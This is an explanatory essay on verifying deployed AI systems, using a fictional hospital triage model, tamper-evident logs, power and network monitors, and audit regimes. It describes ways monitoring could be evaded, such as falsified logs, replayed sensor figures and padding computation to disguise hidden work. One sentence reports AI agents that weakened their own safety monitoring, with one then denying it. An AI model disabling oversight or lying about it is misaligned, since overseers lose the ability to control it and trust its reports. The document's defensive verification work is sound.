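# Verifying that a deployed AI system is still performing its assigned role

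## What has to be verified, and by whom?

Verifying a deployed AI system means checking claims about it without operating it. This is necessary because a system is approved and used at different times, often by different people. After an organisation tests a model, approves it for one job and deploys it, the model runs on servers that the people who approved it may never see. They send text over a network and get text back, but they can't tell from the reply which model wrote it or what instructions it was given.

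In computer security, the prover runs a system and makes claims about it, and the verifier checks those claims without running the system. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses these terms for governments that inspect each other's data centres, but they fit a hospital and its software supplier just as well.

### A model that sorts patient messages

A fictional hospital receives a thousand messages a day from patients through an online portal. A language model reads each message first and labels it emergency, same day or routine. The label determines how soon a nurse opens the message. The model is not allowed to reply to patients. A software company runs the model on its own servers and the hospital pays for the service, so the company is the prover and the hospital is the most obvious verifier.

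Before the service started, the hospital's safety board wrote down exactly what it was approving. This document is the role specification.

| Item | What the board approved |
|---|---|
| Weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | One version of one openly available model, at 16-bit precision, with a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of every file |
| Code | One version of the serving software, including the router that passes messages to the model |
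| System prompt (standing instructions that precede every message) | A 400-word text that defines the three levels |
| Tools | One function, which writes a label into the nurses' queue |
| Settings | Temperature 0, so that the model always takes its most probable next word; no substitute model at busy times |
| Permitted inputs | Messages in English from adult patients |
| Permitted actions | One label per message; no text to patients |
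| Required performance | On 2,000 test messages that nurses sorted by hand, the model labels at least 98% of emergencies as emergencies, and at most 10% of routine messages as emergencies |

Engineers who check model outputs usually work from a shorter list. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) defines a provider's specification as the model's architecture and weights, its numerical precision, its sampling settings and the seed of its random number generator. These determine what the model should output for a given input, apart from some numerical noise. The specification leaves out the tools, the ban on replies and the 98%, which are the things the board cared about most.

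A written statement of which changes require a new review would also help. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, recommends that every certificate include one, along with the conditions the certificate depends on. There is no consensus yet on how large a change must be to require a new review. A hospital that doesn't specify this will have trouble telling a routine software update from a departure from the role.

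### Three claims inside one

When the company tells the hospital that the system is still performing its role, it is making three claims. The installation claim is that the approved components are on the machine. The output claim is that those components alone produced the labels the nurses received. The performance claim is that the labels still sort patients as well as the specification requires.

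The installation claim can be true while the output claim is false. Suppose an inspector visits the company, hashes the weight files and finds that every hash matches. But on busy evenings, the router sends the overflow to a smaller model on another server, and that model's labels go into the same queue. Some patients therefore get their labels from the smaller model, even though the inspector saw the right files.

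The output claim can also be true while the performance claim is false. Suppose the hospital starts prescribing a new drug six months after the model is approved, and stomach pain turns out to be an early sign of a dangerous side effect. Nurses learn this within weeks, but the model keeps labelling stomach pain as routine, even though it is running exactly as approved on messages it is allowed to read.

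Good performance does not prove the other two. The smaller evening model might do well on ordinary days, but the board's evidence came from tests of a different model, and ordinary days include few of the rare emergencies for which the board set its 98% threshold.

Baker and colleagues draw a similar distinction for international agreements, between checking that a model or output was produced as its owner declared and checking that the declared models, data and code have the required properties. They also require the verifier to establish that there are no undeclared uses, which could easily be overlooked in the hospital example. If the company ran an undeclared second program that used the same approved model to draft replies to patients, the system would be breaking its rules even if every label in the nurses' queue were genuine.

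### How a system leaves its role

A fault in the serving software is the least sinister cause and the best documented. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes three overlapping bugs that affected its Claude models. The first began on 5 August, when about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August raised the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. The routing was also "sticky", so a user whose request had gone to the wrong kind of server was likely to have the next one sent there too. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

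The other two bugs came from deployments on 25 and 26 August. One sometimes gave high probability to words that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in answers to English questions. The other was in a compiler, the software that translates a program for a particular chip, and sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

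Anthropic deployed its routing fix on 4 September, thirty days after the fault began, and posted a notice, *Model output quality* (2025), on its public status page on 9 September. User complaints had set off the investigation. Anthropic's own evaluations had missed the problem, partly because the model often recovers from an isolated mistake, and the company's privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

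A fault like this can last because a small daily audit can easily miss it. At a misrouting rate of 0.8%, eight of the hospital's thousand daily messages would be misrouted. An auditor who drew 50 of the day's messages at random would have about a 33% chance (1 − 0.992^50) of drawing at least one misrouted message, and would then still have to recognise the label as wrong. At a rate of 16%, the auditor would almost certainly draw one. Since Anthropic traced the faults to routing, configuration and compiled code, a check of the weight files alone would presumably have found nothing wrong on any of the thirty days.

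In the second case, many companies serve one model. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, publishes the weights of its model Kimi K2, and anyone with suitable hardware can sell access to it. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sent a set of 4,000 test requests to each vendor and compared the responses with those of Moonshot AI's official service. It measured the share of tool calls (structured requests by the model for another program to act) that were in a valid format, and whether the vendor and the official service called a tool in response to the same test requests. It measured this agreement with the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the vendor's tool calls that the official service also made and R is the share of the official service's tool calls that the vendor also made.

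In the tests of 15 November 2025 on the K2 0905 version, the official service produced 1,274 tool calls, all valid. Through the vendor Together, 355 of 1,266 calls had an invalid format, which left 71.96% valid. Every call through Groq was valid, but the F1 score was only 69.52%, so the model was calling tools on noticeably different occasions than on the official service. Nebius had the lowest F1 score, 50.60%, and produced just 644 calls. These gaps are large even compared with the model's natural variation. When Moonshot AI reran its own service, the F1 score averaged 84% and never fell below 82.71%. The company accepts any score above 80%, so a small deviation could still go undetected.

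These problems can arise even when the vendor is honest. Moonshot AI's advice to vendors covers outdated software versions, malformed identifiers in the message history and the lack of a mechanism that forces output into the right format. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, from April 2026, the company added that many odd benchmark scores came from wrong sampling settings, and that differences between third-party services and its own were widespread, even though the vendors were all offering nominally the same model.

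Some sellers have a motive to substitute a smaller model, because it costs less to run. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) examined three unofficial resellers of well-known models. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. In addition, 11 of 24 endpoints failed a statistical fingerprint test, which supports the suspicion of a swap but doesn't prove it. The drop in accuracy would be a problem for a hospital whatever its cause.

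A prover may also change the system on purpose and in good faith, without asking anyone who relies on it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traced a new round of complaints to the product built around the company's models. On 4 March, Anthropic had lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium to make responses faster. On 26 March, it had shipped a caching change with a bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every turn instead of once. A later edit to the system prompt reduced quality further. The API and the servers that run the models were working properly, so a verifier who checked only those would have found the right model running correctly and missed the decline in the product.

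An intruder does not need to change the model either. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) distinguish the trained model from its configured deployment, which includes the system prompt, the tools and the credentials. They argue that most weaknesses lie in the deployment, where an attacker can inject instructions, steal credentials or abuse tool access without changing the weights. In the hospital, someone with a stolen password could write false labels into the nurses' queue.

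Finally, the system can leave its role by its own actions. Suppose the queue has a comment field that patients can read. If the model adds a sentence of advice to a label, it has used its only tool to reply to a patient. The installation claim and the output claim are both still true, because the approved model did write that sentence. A filter outside the model that accepts only the three labels would prevent this, but the verifier would then have to check the filter too.

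### Four verifiers

The company's own auditor has the most direct access to the system and can open the logs, list the files on the servers and question the engineers. But colleagues with administrator rights produce much of that evidence, and the auditor has to distrust any records they can edit. Everyone else has some reason to distrust the auditor, whose employer has an interest in the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* treats internal audit alone as too dependent on the company to give outsiders credible assurance.

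The customer, here the hospital, sees what comes back over the network and a bill. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how much a buyer can learn from these by buying access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 through 20 resellers and comparing the results with those from the official services. Four resellers returned tool calls in response to requests that had tools switched off. Five reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens (the word fragments by which providers charge) than the official service did for identical requests. Nine returned answers that differed measurably from the official ones for at least one of the models.

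The team could not establish which model sat behind any of these services, because the reseller controls the model name in the response. When Wu and colleagues repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later, seven of 35 combinations of reseller and model had moved into or out of the suspicious group, and the forbidden tool calls had disappeared. A customer therefore cannot rely on the model name in the response or on test results that are a few weeks old.

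A regulator has legal powers that the customer lacks. The EU's AI Act, in the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" as high-risk, though lawyers could dispute whether a system that sorts portal messages qualifies. If it does, and once the Act's high-risk rules apply, Article 74 gives market surveillance authorities full access to the documentation and the training, validation and testing data. To see source code, they must make a reasoned request and meet two further conditions, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act. Authorities can use their powers remotely, according to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 74* page.

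The provider wrote most of this extensive documentation, and it describes the system as designed, so the regulator cannot use it to determine which model sorted the messages at eight o'clock last night.

A regulator or a customer can hire outside auditors, whose certainty rises with access and cost. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes four levels of audit. At the lowest, auditors work for a few weeks or months, largely trust the company's statements, and cost perhaps $300,000 to $600,000. At the next level, for about $1 million or more, they confirm that the model they examined is the one in use, but still assume that nobody is actively deceiving them. Only the highest level assumes that the company is determined to deceive the auditors. It requires evidence from the hardware itself and unannounced inspections, and the paper judged it infeasible as of January 2026. These prices are for audits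 of leading AI developers, but even a small fraction of them would be hard to justify for a service that sorts messages, which is a good reason to want evidence that machines can produce and check cheaply.

The rival state has the hardest task. It might badly want to know whether a huge data centre that another government describes as a health service is really training a weapons model, though it would have little interest in patient messages. Baker and colleagues write about this setting, with thousands of high-end AI chips running for months. Their verifier has to consider that the prover may be a government with power over the companies and staff involved, that the chip supplier may have built in a back door, and that someone may have tampered with the monitoring devices. The prover also fears that an inspection is a pretext for stealing its models, so it will want the verifier to learn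 little beyond the verdict.

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting AI systems in use. Fifteen rely on technology that major providers already have in production, but Ansari found none of the twenty adequate against a highly technically capable state that runs the system itself. Evidence that would satisfy a hospital may therefore be useless to a state trying to verify a rival's system.

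### Four cryptographic tools

Most of the technical evidence that these verifiers could use depends on the same few tools.

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for SHA-256, a common choice. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, so changing one letter to a capital changes the whole result. Finding different data with a given hash by trial and error would take on the order of 2^256 attempts. The hospital can therefore store the hash of a large weight file and later compare it with a fresh hash of the file on the server. This comparison is only useful if the hospital keeps the stored hash where the company cannot change it, because anyone who replaces the file could otherwise replace the stored hash with one that matches.

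A digital signature ties data to the holder of a key. The signer has a private key, which stays secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. If the safety board signs the list of approved hashes, a nurse, a judge or the company can check the signature with the board's public key. The check fails if anyone has altered even one character of the list. A signature shows who vouched for a statement and that the statement has not changed since, but it does not show that the statement is true, because the company can sign a false log entry.

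A message authentication code does a similar job with one secret key that both sides share. The sorting server computes a short tag from the key and the message "patient 4127: emergency", and the queue recomputes the tag and rejects the label if the two differ. This is faster than a signature and prevents an intruder who lacks the key from forging a label, but it cannot settle a dispute between the two key holders. If the company says the label was "emergency" and the hospital says it was "routine", a regulator who sees a valid tag cannot tell which of them made it.

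A nonce is a fresh random number that the verifier sends as a challenge. Suppose the hospital asks the server each morning for a signed report of the hash of its weights. Without a nonce, the company could save one accurate report and resend it every day after changing the model. With a nonce, each report has to contain that morning's number, so the hospital can reject an old one. The nonce shows that someone with the key signed the report after the challenge arrived, but it doesn't show what the machine did between reports.

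## Which records can be rewritten without anyone noticing?

The hospital needs other records to find out what the machine did between two signed reports, and most of those come from the company's own servers. Their value as evidence depends on where the content came from and whether people could alter it afterwards. A record can be reliable in one of these respects but not the other.

### Origin and afterwards

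A record passes the origin test if the machine's physical state or activity produced its content, and fails if software could have written something else. Readings from a current meter clamped around a server's power cable pass, because they rise when the chip draws more current. Such a record is physically tied, meaning that a different state of the machine would have left a different record. The log line "approved model loaded" fails, because a programmer can make a program print that line no matter what it has loaded.

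The afterwards test is whether someone could change the record later without leaving a trace. A record is overwritable if they could, and tamper-evident if a later check would reveal the change. The two tests give four combinations.

| | Someone could change it without a trace | A later check would reveal a change |
|---|---|---|
| **Software composed the content** | A text file in which the server notes the model it has loaded | A hash-chained log in which the server noted the wrong model |
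| **The machine's activity produced the content** | An honest power reading that the company keeps in an ordinary file | The same reading, with a hash that the hospital received within a minute |

In a hash-chained log, each entry contains the hash of the one before it, so a later edit breaks the chain. The chain doesn't detect entries that were false from the start, and it preserves them along with the rest. A power reading in an ordinary file may be accurate when recorded, but anyone with write access can later change it from 310 watts to 640.

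Archivists similarly distinguish a record's authenticity from its integrity. The National Academies, in a report that covers digital records, call a record authentic if it is what it purports to be and an authorised person or agency issued it. A record has integrity if nobody has altered it in a way that makes it unfit for use. An authorised company can still issue a false log, so the origin test is harder to pass than the archivists' test of authenticity.

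The two tests also need different remedies. In *AI Agents Need Data Integrity* (Schneier on Security, 2025), Bruce Schneier and Davi Ottenheimer treat the integrity of inputs, processing and storage as separate problems. For storage they recommend cryptography that makes undetected changes infeasible, and for inputs they recommend signed sensor data and several channels that can be compared. A hospital that pays only for the cryptography has addressed the afterwards test but not the origin test.

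### A cheaper model at 02:00

Suppose that at 02:00 someone at the company replaces the approved model with a cheaper one under the same name. At 09:00, hospital staff ask whether anything changed overnight.

The text log may well show an accidental change, since serving software often records which files it loads. But someone who made the switch deliberately can delete that line or set up the server to log the approved name. A log with nothing unusual in it is therefore almost useless to the hospital, because it would look the same whether or not someone had made the switch.

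The hash-chained log is better if the server recorded the truth at 02:00 and the hospital received a later hash before anyone edited the entry, because the company then can't change the entry without detection. If the server falsely recorded the approved name, the log passes every check, but the company still had to decide to lie at 02:00, before it knew whether anyone would ask.

**The security chip's register** is a small store that software can add hashes to but can't set to a chosen value. If the loading program adds a hash of each weight file before loading it, the cheaper model changes the register, and nobody can restore the approved value without a restart. If the loading program skips that step, the register still holds Monday's value. So the chip protects the record well once it is made, but relies on the loading program to make it correctly.

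**The power meter** can work without the company's software, and different models produce different patterns of power use. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) recorded the power use of a data-centre GPU (the type of chip that runs most AI models) about seven times a second for two minutes at a time. A classifier trained on these recordings identified a language model's family correctly 95% of the time. However, the team used ordinary software to read the chip's own sensors rather than a separate meter, and they kept the chip busy throughout.

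The hospital's server is rarely busy, since a thousand messages a day is one every 86 seconds on average, and presumably fewer at night. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) measured a small Llama model and found that each step in the GPU's power draw matches a request arriving or finishing. Lower power draw after 02:00 may therefore only mean that the patients are asleep. The hospital could control for this by sending the same hundred test messages at fixed hours and comparing the power traces.

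Even then, the existing monitors measure something slightly different. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe to a GPU's power supply and distinguished training, ordinary model use and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. The approved model and its cheap replacement both count as ordinary use, so this classifier would not detect the switch at 02:00.

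*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a method closer to what the hospital needs. Kimpson recorded a GPU's supply current during declared work and built a monitor that flags current unlike those recordings. On the test day, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared model use, with a median delay of three seconds. However, Kimpson used one small model on one GPU and did not test whether the monitor detects the replacement of one model by another. Even if it does, the hospital would learn from an alarm only that the chip's activity at 02:00 differed from what was declared, not what had changed.

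**The network tap** hashes the traffic on the cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes such taps for whole data centres. The hashes alone reveal nothing about the model, but if the company later alters its record of what it sent, the record will no longer match them. The hospital can ask for the night's traffic, check it against the hashes and rerun the messages through the approved model to see whether the labels match. If the company had used a different model, the two would often agree because there are only three possible labels. If they agree on 95% of messages, rerunning 50 messages has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95^50) of showing at least one difference, provided the rerun is exact.

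A tap that also recorded packet timing and size might identify the model without a rerun. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez et al., 2026) used encrypted traffic to identify which of ten models was answering, with 97.7% accuracy averaged over the models. The method needed labelled recordings of all ten models, and those models wrote whole answers. A model that returned only a one-word label would produce much less traffic to measure.

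The meter helps check the installation claim, but checking the output claim requires the tap, because only the traffic contains the labels that the nurses received.

### Seals, locks and write-once discs

Three terms for protected storage are easy to confuse. Tamper-resistant storage makes changes difficult, as a locked cabinet does, but someone who gets past the lock may leave no sign. Tamper-evident storage reveals changes without preventing them, like the seal on a medicine bottle. Write-once storage accepts data only once. The classic example is a recordable optical disc, which writing alters irreversibly, although someone could still destroy or replace the disc. The hospital can't guard the company's building, so it should care most about whether a change would show.

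*Content Immutable Storage*, an IBM report by Hsu, Huang and Ong (2004), describes how optical discs became too slow and expensive as the volume of business records grew. Vendors had turned to ordinary rewritable disks with elaborate software to block overwriting. The researchers considered this inadequate against insiders, because a complicated program has more places to attack and anyone who defeats it can rewrite the disk underneath.

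In a companion report, *Fossilization*, Hsu and Ong (2004) go further and argue that write-once storage alone adds nothing to trust, because a record can be falsified in three ways without touching the stored data. Suppose the company burns the entry for 02:00 onto a disc. It can alter the separate description of which blocks make up the record, so that a new block replaces an old one. It can remove the entry from the index, so that a search for Tuesday night finds nothing. Or it can install a filter that changes the entry on its way from the disc to the auditor's screen.

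Hsu and Ong therefore want the description and the index in write-once storage as well, and they suggest that auditors read the disc with their own software. They also mention scanning the whole disc but dismiss this as impractical for the volume of records kept in 2004. It would be easy for the hospital, because a year of labels is 365,000 short entries, or about 73 megabytes at 200 bytes each.

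All of this concerns the afterwards test. Hsu and Ong aim to prevent "the changing of history", and they largely trust organisations to record events correctly to begin with. They reason that a business needs accurate records for its daily work, that periodic audits keep record-keepers honest, and that people can rarely foresee which false entry will benefit them later. That may hold for a company's sales records, but it fails for the switch at 02:00, because the company knows as it starts the cheaper model exactly which line the hospital would object to.

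### Records that a system makes about itself

Election officials faced the same difficulty with touch-screen voting machines. A basic machine keeps the only record of the votes, so an official who doubts the total has nothing independent to compare it with. *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems* (Rivest and Wack, 2006) proposed a standard for avoiding this. A voting system is software-independent if an unnoticed mistake or deliberate change in its software cannot undetectably alter the election result.

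Under this definition, the software may still contain many errors, as long as a wrong result can be detected. A touch-screen machine that also prints each vote on paper for the voter to check meets the standard, because a recount of the paper would expose a false total. In the strong form of software independence, officials can also use the paper to correct the result without rerunning the election.

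The software that decides which model to run on the company's servers can also write the log and fill in the model's name, so a single instruction to falsify the records can make them all wrong in the same way. Gargiulo and Kulp find this weakness in the figures a GPU reports about its own power and temperature. The operator controls the software that reads the sensors, and could therefore invent the figures or replay old ones from an approved job.

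Asking a language model which model it is works no better, since a system prompt can specify the answer. A verifier also cannot assume that an AI agent will report its own conduct truthfully. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring and that one had then denied it.

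A second copy of the log doesn't solve the problem. Draft voting guidelines would have accepted two electronic records on systems from different vendors, but Rivest and Wack recommended dropping that option because both records would still depend on software. If the company streams its log to the hospital, the company can't edit the hospital's copy, but it still writes the entries.

The hospital does have something like the paper ballots, because its own portal received every message and its own queue received every label. The approved weights are openly available, so the hospital can run the approved model on last night's messages and compare the labels, which is called a recomputation check. For the labels, this comes close to software independence from the company, because a hidden change on the company's servers could not alter many labels without risking exposure.

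Rivest and Wack allow for checks that detect errors only with some probability. In some cryptographic voting schemes, a voter has at least a 1/2 chance of catching a misrecorded vote. If the checks are independent, the chance that ten misrecorded votes all go undetected is at most 1 in 1,024. The same arithmetic applies when a hospital rechecks a random sample of labels.

The comparison with voting has limits. A voter can check by eye that the paper shows her choice, but a nurse who sees that a label is wrong can't see which model produced it, so the hospital needs separate software for its recount. Errors are also harder to correct in time. Officials can recount ballots before anyone takes office, but by the time the hospital recomputes Tuesday's labels, a patient with an emergency may have waited all night. Finally, the definition covers only the correctness of the result, so a recount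 of the labels would not reveal an undeclared use of the model.

### How physical is a physical record?

Software still reads every physical record in the end. The current meter needs a converter that turns current into numbers, a program that saves them and another that decides whether they look normal. Kimpson's experiments show that this last step can fail badly. The monitor gets its alarm threshold from recordings of declared work. When Kimpson added eighteen five-second windows of training to 340 windows of declared work, the monitor missed one hidden training run completely. It raised no extra alarms on declared work, so a verifier would have noticed nothing. A test with undisguised training would not have exposed the fault either, because the monitor still flagged over 99% of that.

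Whether a record can be rewritten unnoticed depends largely on who controls the software. The company can rewrite any program on its own servers, but it would need access to the hospital's meter to rewrite the program there. The hospital can also keep the raw readings, about 35 gigabytes a day at Kimpson's sampling rate, and have someone else analyse them with a different program. Some parts of the monitoring equipment need no software. For example, Cankaya and colleagues put a passive splitter on the optical fibre that carries the hashes to the verifier, so the prover receives the same light and can check every hash on its own equipment.

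The remedy for corrupted recordings is simpler. Kimpson recommends that the verifier witness the recording and then test the monitor with work that closely resembles what it is supposed to catch. For example, the hospital could have the company deliberately switch to a cheaper model with an inspector present and see whether the alarm goes off.

A physical tie makes a record more expensive to fake, but not impossible. A determined company could run pointless calculations alongside the cheaper model until the electric current looked right. Hsu and colleagues accepted the same limit for storage in 2004, when they wrote of raising the "cost and conspicuity" of an attack.

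Deleting a line from a text log takes a few seconds. Hiding training is harder, and researchers have begun to measure how much time and computation it adds. The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28% to 69%. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated the power use of a whole data centre and tried eight ways of hiding training from its meter. Only varying the amount of work in each training step to an extreme degree worked. It hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the monitor still caught at least 87% of such runs over a full day. In small-scale tests, this disguise required 93% to 267% more computation to train a model to the same standard.

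Whether this much extra computation would deter a prover depends on what it stands to gain. The company would switch to a smaller model to save money, and pointless calculations would use up some of the chip time the switch freed. They might not use up all of it, and the measurements are for hiding training, so passing off one model as another could take much less extra computation. Still, the company has less reason to cheat if it would save little money.

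A government that wants a secret weapons model might be willing to use three times the computation. Against such a prover, a limit on the amount of hidden work may be more useful than an alarm. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), by the same three researchers, derives an upper bound on the amount of hidden computation consistent with a power trace, whatever its purpose. The bound is much tighter if the verifier can rerun the declared work.

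## How does a log show that it has been altered?

The hash-chained log on the company's server helps the hospital only if someone outside the company holds a later hash. Every tamper-evident log design has some version of this condition, and much of the work since 1991 has focused on meeting it more efficiently.

Inventors first faced this problem when they needed to prove when they had an idea. A laboratory notebook does this well because its numbered pages are sewn in, so removing one leaves a mark. Digital files lack this physical evidence, so *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) uses hashes to link each document to the ones before it.

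### Three entries and one edit

Suppose the server logs three labels on Tuesday night. It hashes each entry together with the hash from the line above. The table uses invented four-character hashes in place of real 64-character ones.

| Line | Entry | Hash from the line above | Hash of this line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 01:58, patient 4127, routine | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | 02:03, patient 3350, emergency | 7c1e | b94a |
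| 3 | 02:11, patient 1806, routine | b94a | 20df |

On Wednesday someone changes "emergency" in line 2 to "routine". The hash of line 2 is now e583, but line 3 still contains the original hash, b94a, so anyone who recomputes the chain will find the mismatch. Correcting line 3 would change its hash too, and the final hash of the chain would no longer be 20df. The hospital will notice this if it received 20df on Tuesday night. But if nobody outside the company received it, a chain recomputed from line 2 onwards looks as valid as the original.

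Someone can also remove entries from the end of the log without breaking the chain, because lines 1 and 2 still form a valid chain without line 3. *BioFirewall* (2026), a screening system for AI agents that design genomes, addresses this by letting the verifier supply the latest hash and the number of entries from a separate source. The hospital would therefore want to store "3 entries, ending in 20df" separately from the log.

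In Haber and Stornetta's time-stamping scheme, the service's customers hold the evidence of alteration. Each customer gets a signed certificate containing data from the previous customer's request, and is told who came next. A sceptic can ask the next customer for their certificate, then continue along the chain. The service could still cheat by preparing a fake chain long enough to exhaust the sceptic, so the scheme works best when the customers don't all know each other.

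### A new key for every entry

A server can also tag each entry with a message authentication code. But the server needs the secret key to compute the tags, so an intruder who takes over the server gets the key too.

In the late 1990s, Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee, and also Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey, showed how using each key only once limits the entries an intruder can forge. The server tags the first entry with key K₁, computes K₂ = H(K₁), where H is a hash function, and erases K₁. It then tags the second entry with K₂ and repeats the process for each new entry. An intruder who arrives just before entry 500 finds K₅₀₀ and can forge that entry and everything after it. Forging entry 499 would require K₄₉₉, which the intruder can't feasibly compute from K₅₀₀. An auditor who kept a secure copy of K₁ can derive all the keys and check all the tags.

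Bellare and Yee called this property forward integrity. It protects earlier log entries from someone who gains control later, such as a burglar or an employee who turns dishonest in June. The company started the server and could have copied K₁ on the first day, so protecting the hospital from the company would require keeping K₁ in hardware that the company cannot read.

The tags are message authentication codes, so they can't settle a dispute between the company and a hospital that keeps K₁ to check the log, since both hold the key.

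### Nitro and the cost of logging everything

Until recently this kind of protection was slow. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues built a faster logger called Nitro (*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, 2025). It records system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system, for example to open a file or start another program. If someone at the company loaded a cheaper model at 02:00, Nitro would record that the model's weight file was opened.

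Nitro is designed to detect tampering by an intruder who takes full control of a server and then tries to remove traces of the break-in. The server logs the attack shortly before the intruder gains full control. Some earlier loggers queued entries and processed them later, which left time to tamper with the queue. Nitro computes each entry's tag while handling the system call and immediately replaces the key, so the old key is gone before the intruder can look for it. The design assumes that nobody can recover an overwritten key, that the auditor chose the starting secret, and that the logs regularly go to a separate machine that the auditor trusts.

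Nitro's two main predecessors store tags differently. KennyLoggings stores one readable tag per entry, which adds about 5% to storage and 40% to running time. Each tag remains valid for the log up to that entry, so an auditor cannot detect that someone has deleted everything after it. QuickLog2 keeps one combined tag for a whole batch. Any change makes the check fail, but the auditor cannot tell which entry changed. Nitro also keeps a combined tag, but occasionally stores an encrypted copy of it. These copies let the auditor see how far the log is intact, and a log that has been cut off fails the check.

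Most of Nitro's speed comes from engineering. It runs inside the Linux kernel through eBPF, which can add small, pre-checked programs without rebuilding the kernel. Each processor core has its own key, so the cores don't wait for each other. In one test, a compact format reduced the average entry from 850 bytes to 24. On a 36-core machine, Nitro's secrets take up about 1.2 kilobytes, compared with 3.2 megabytes for KennyLoggings.

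Zhao and colleagues report improvements of 10 to 25 times in stress tests and 2 to 10 times with ordinary programs such as a web browser. They also measured how many entries each logger dropped when overloaded. Nitro lost between 0 and 2.2% across seven stress tests. The losses of 31% to 98% that the paper attributes to "other logging systems" are for QuickLog2 alone. eAudit, a fast logger with no cryptographic protection, lost less than 5%. When the team added Nitro's cryptography to eAudit without redesigning the rest, losses rose to between 10% and 52%. The eAudit comparison is probably more useful, because it suggests that a company can't simply add tamper evidence to its existing logger.

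Any of these systems could easily handle a thousand patient messages a day. But the company may serve many customers from the same machines, and a logger that drops entries under load would drop them on busy evenings, when the router in the hospital example sends messages to the smaller model.

### From a chain to a tree

To check one old entry in a chain, the hospital has to recompute every line from that entry to a hash it trusts. With a million entries, this could take a million steps, and the hospital would need the later entries or at least their hashes. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, arranged the hashes in a tree instead. Ralph Merkle had earlier used such trees, now called Merkle trees, for a directory of public keys.

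Suppose a log has four entries with hashes h₁ to h₄. The server hashes h₁ and h₂ together to get h₁₂, does the same with h₃ and h₄ to get h₃₄, and hashes those two results to get the root. Changing any entry changes the root. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, which is called an inclusion proof, the company sends the entry itself, h₄ and h₁₂. The hospital hashes the entry to get h₃, hashes h₃ with h₄ to get h₃₄, hashes h₁₂ with h₃₄, and checks whether the result matches the root.

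Each extra level doubles the number of entries and adds only one hash to the proof. Twenty levels hold 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries, so a log of one million entries needs a proof of 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. The hospital would take about 2.7 years to fill such a log, and could then check any one patient's label without receiving anyone else's messages.

A log also has to grow without losing or changing its earlier entries. Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach designed trees for this purpose in 2009, and *Right to History* (2026) cites their result that a log of 80 million events needs only 3 kilobytes of proof. A consistency proof shows that an older tree is the beginning of a newer one. Suppose the log has four entries on Monday and eight on Tuesday. Tuesday's root is the hash of Monday's root joined to a hash that covers the four new entries. The company sends the hospital the hash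 that covers the new entries, and the hospital combines it with the Monday root in its files. If the result matches Tuesday's root, nobody has changed or removed Monday's entries. Other log sizes can require a few more hashes.

Certificate Transparency applies this to public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. A site's owner can search the logs for certificates that someone obtained in the site's name. The system now covers billions of certificates, according to *Right to History*.

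### Who else has seen the root?

Trees don't prevent the company from keeping two logs. It could show the hospital a tree in which the approved model sorted every message and show the regulator one that includes the evening overflow. Each tree would have its own root, and every proof within it would check out. To make sure they all see the same root, the verifiers have to communicate. If the hospital and the regulator compare the roots they received for Tuesday, they will immediately find the discrepancy.

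Publishing the root does the same for people who have never met. Bayer and colleagues proposed printing a daily root in newspaper advertisements, because libraries in many places keep newspapers and nobody can alter all the copies. The company Surety has run a hash chain since 1995, and Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020) shows Haber with the chain's current hash in the New York Times.

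Haber and Stornetta had also suggested using the document's hash to determine which clients must sign it, so that the person with the document can't choose the witnesses. If half of all clients would sign a false date and 60 signatures are required, a forger would need to try about 2⁶⁰ versions of the document, roughly a billion billion, to find one whose hash selects 60 clients who would all sign the false date.

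All of these methods leave a gap between an event and its sealing, which happens when a hash covering the event reaches someone else. During that gap, the company can alter the record without being detected. If it publishes a root at midnight, it has 22 hours to change the record of an event at 02:00. If it sends the hospital a root every minute, it has at most one minute. The hospital should also treat a missing root as a warning, since otherwise the company could lengthen the gap by withholding roots.

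A timestamp shows only the latest date an entry could have been written. An entry under Tuesday's root existed when the root was published, but someone could have written it a week earlier.

### Audit logs for AI agents

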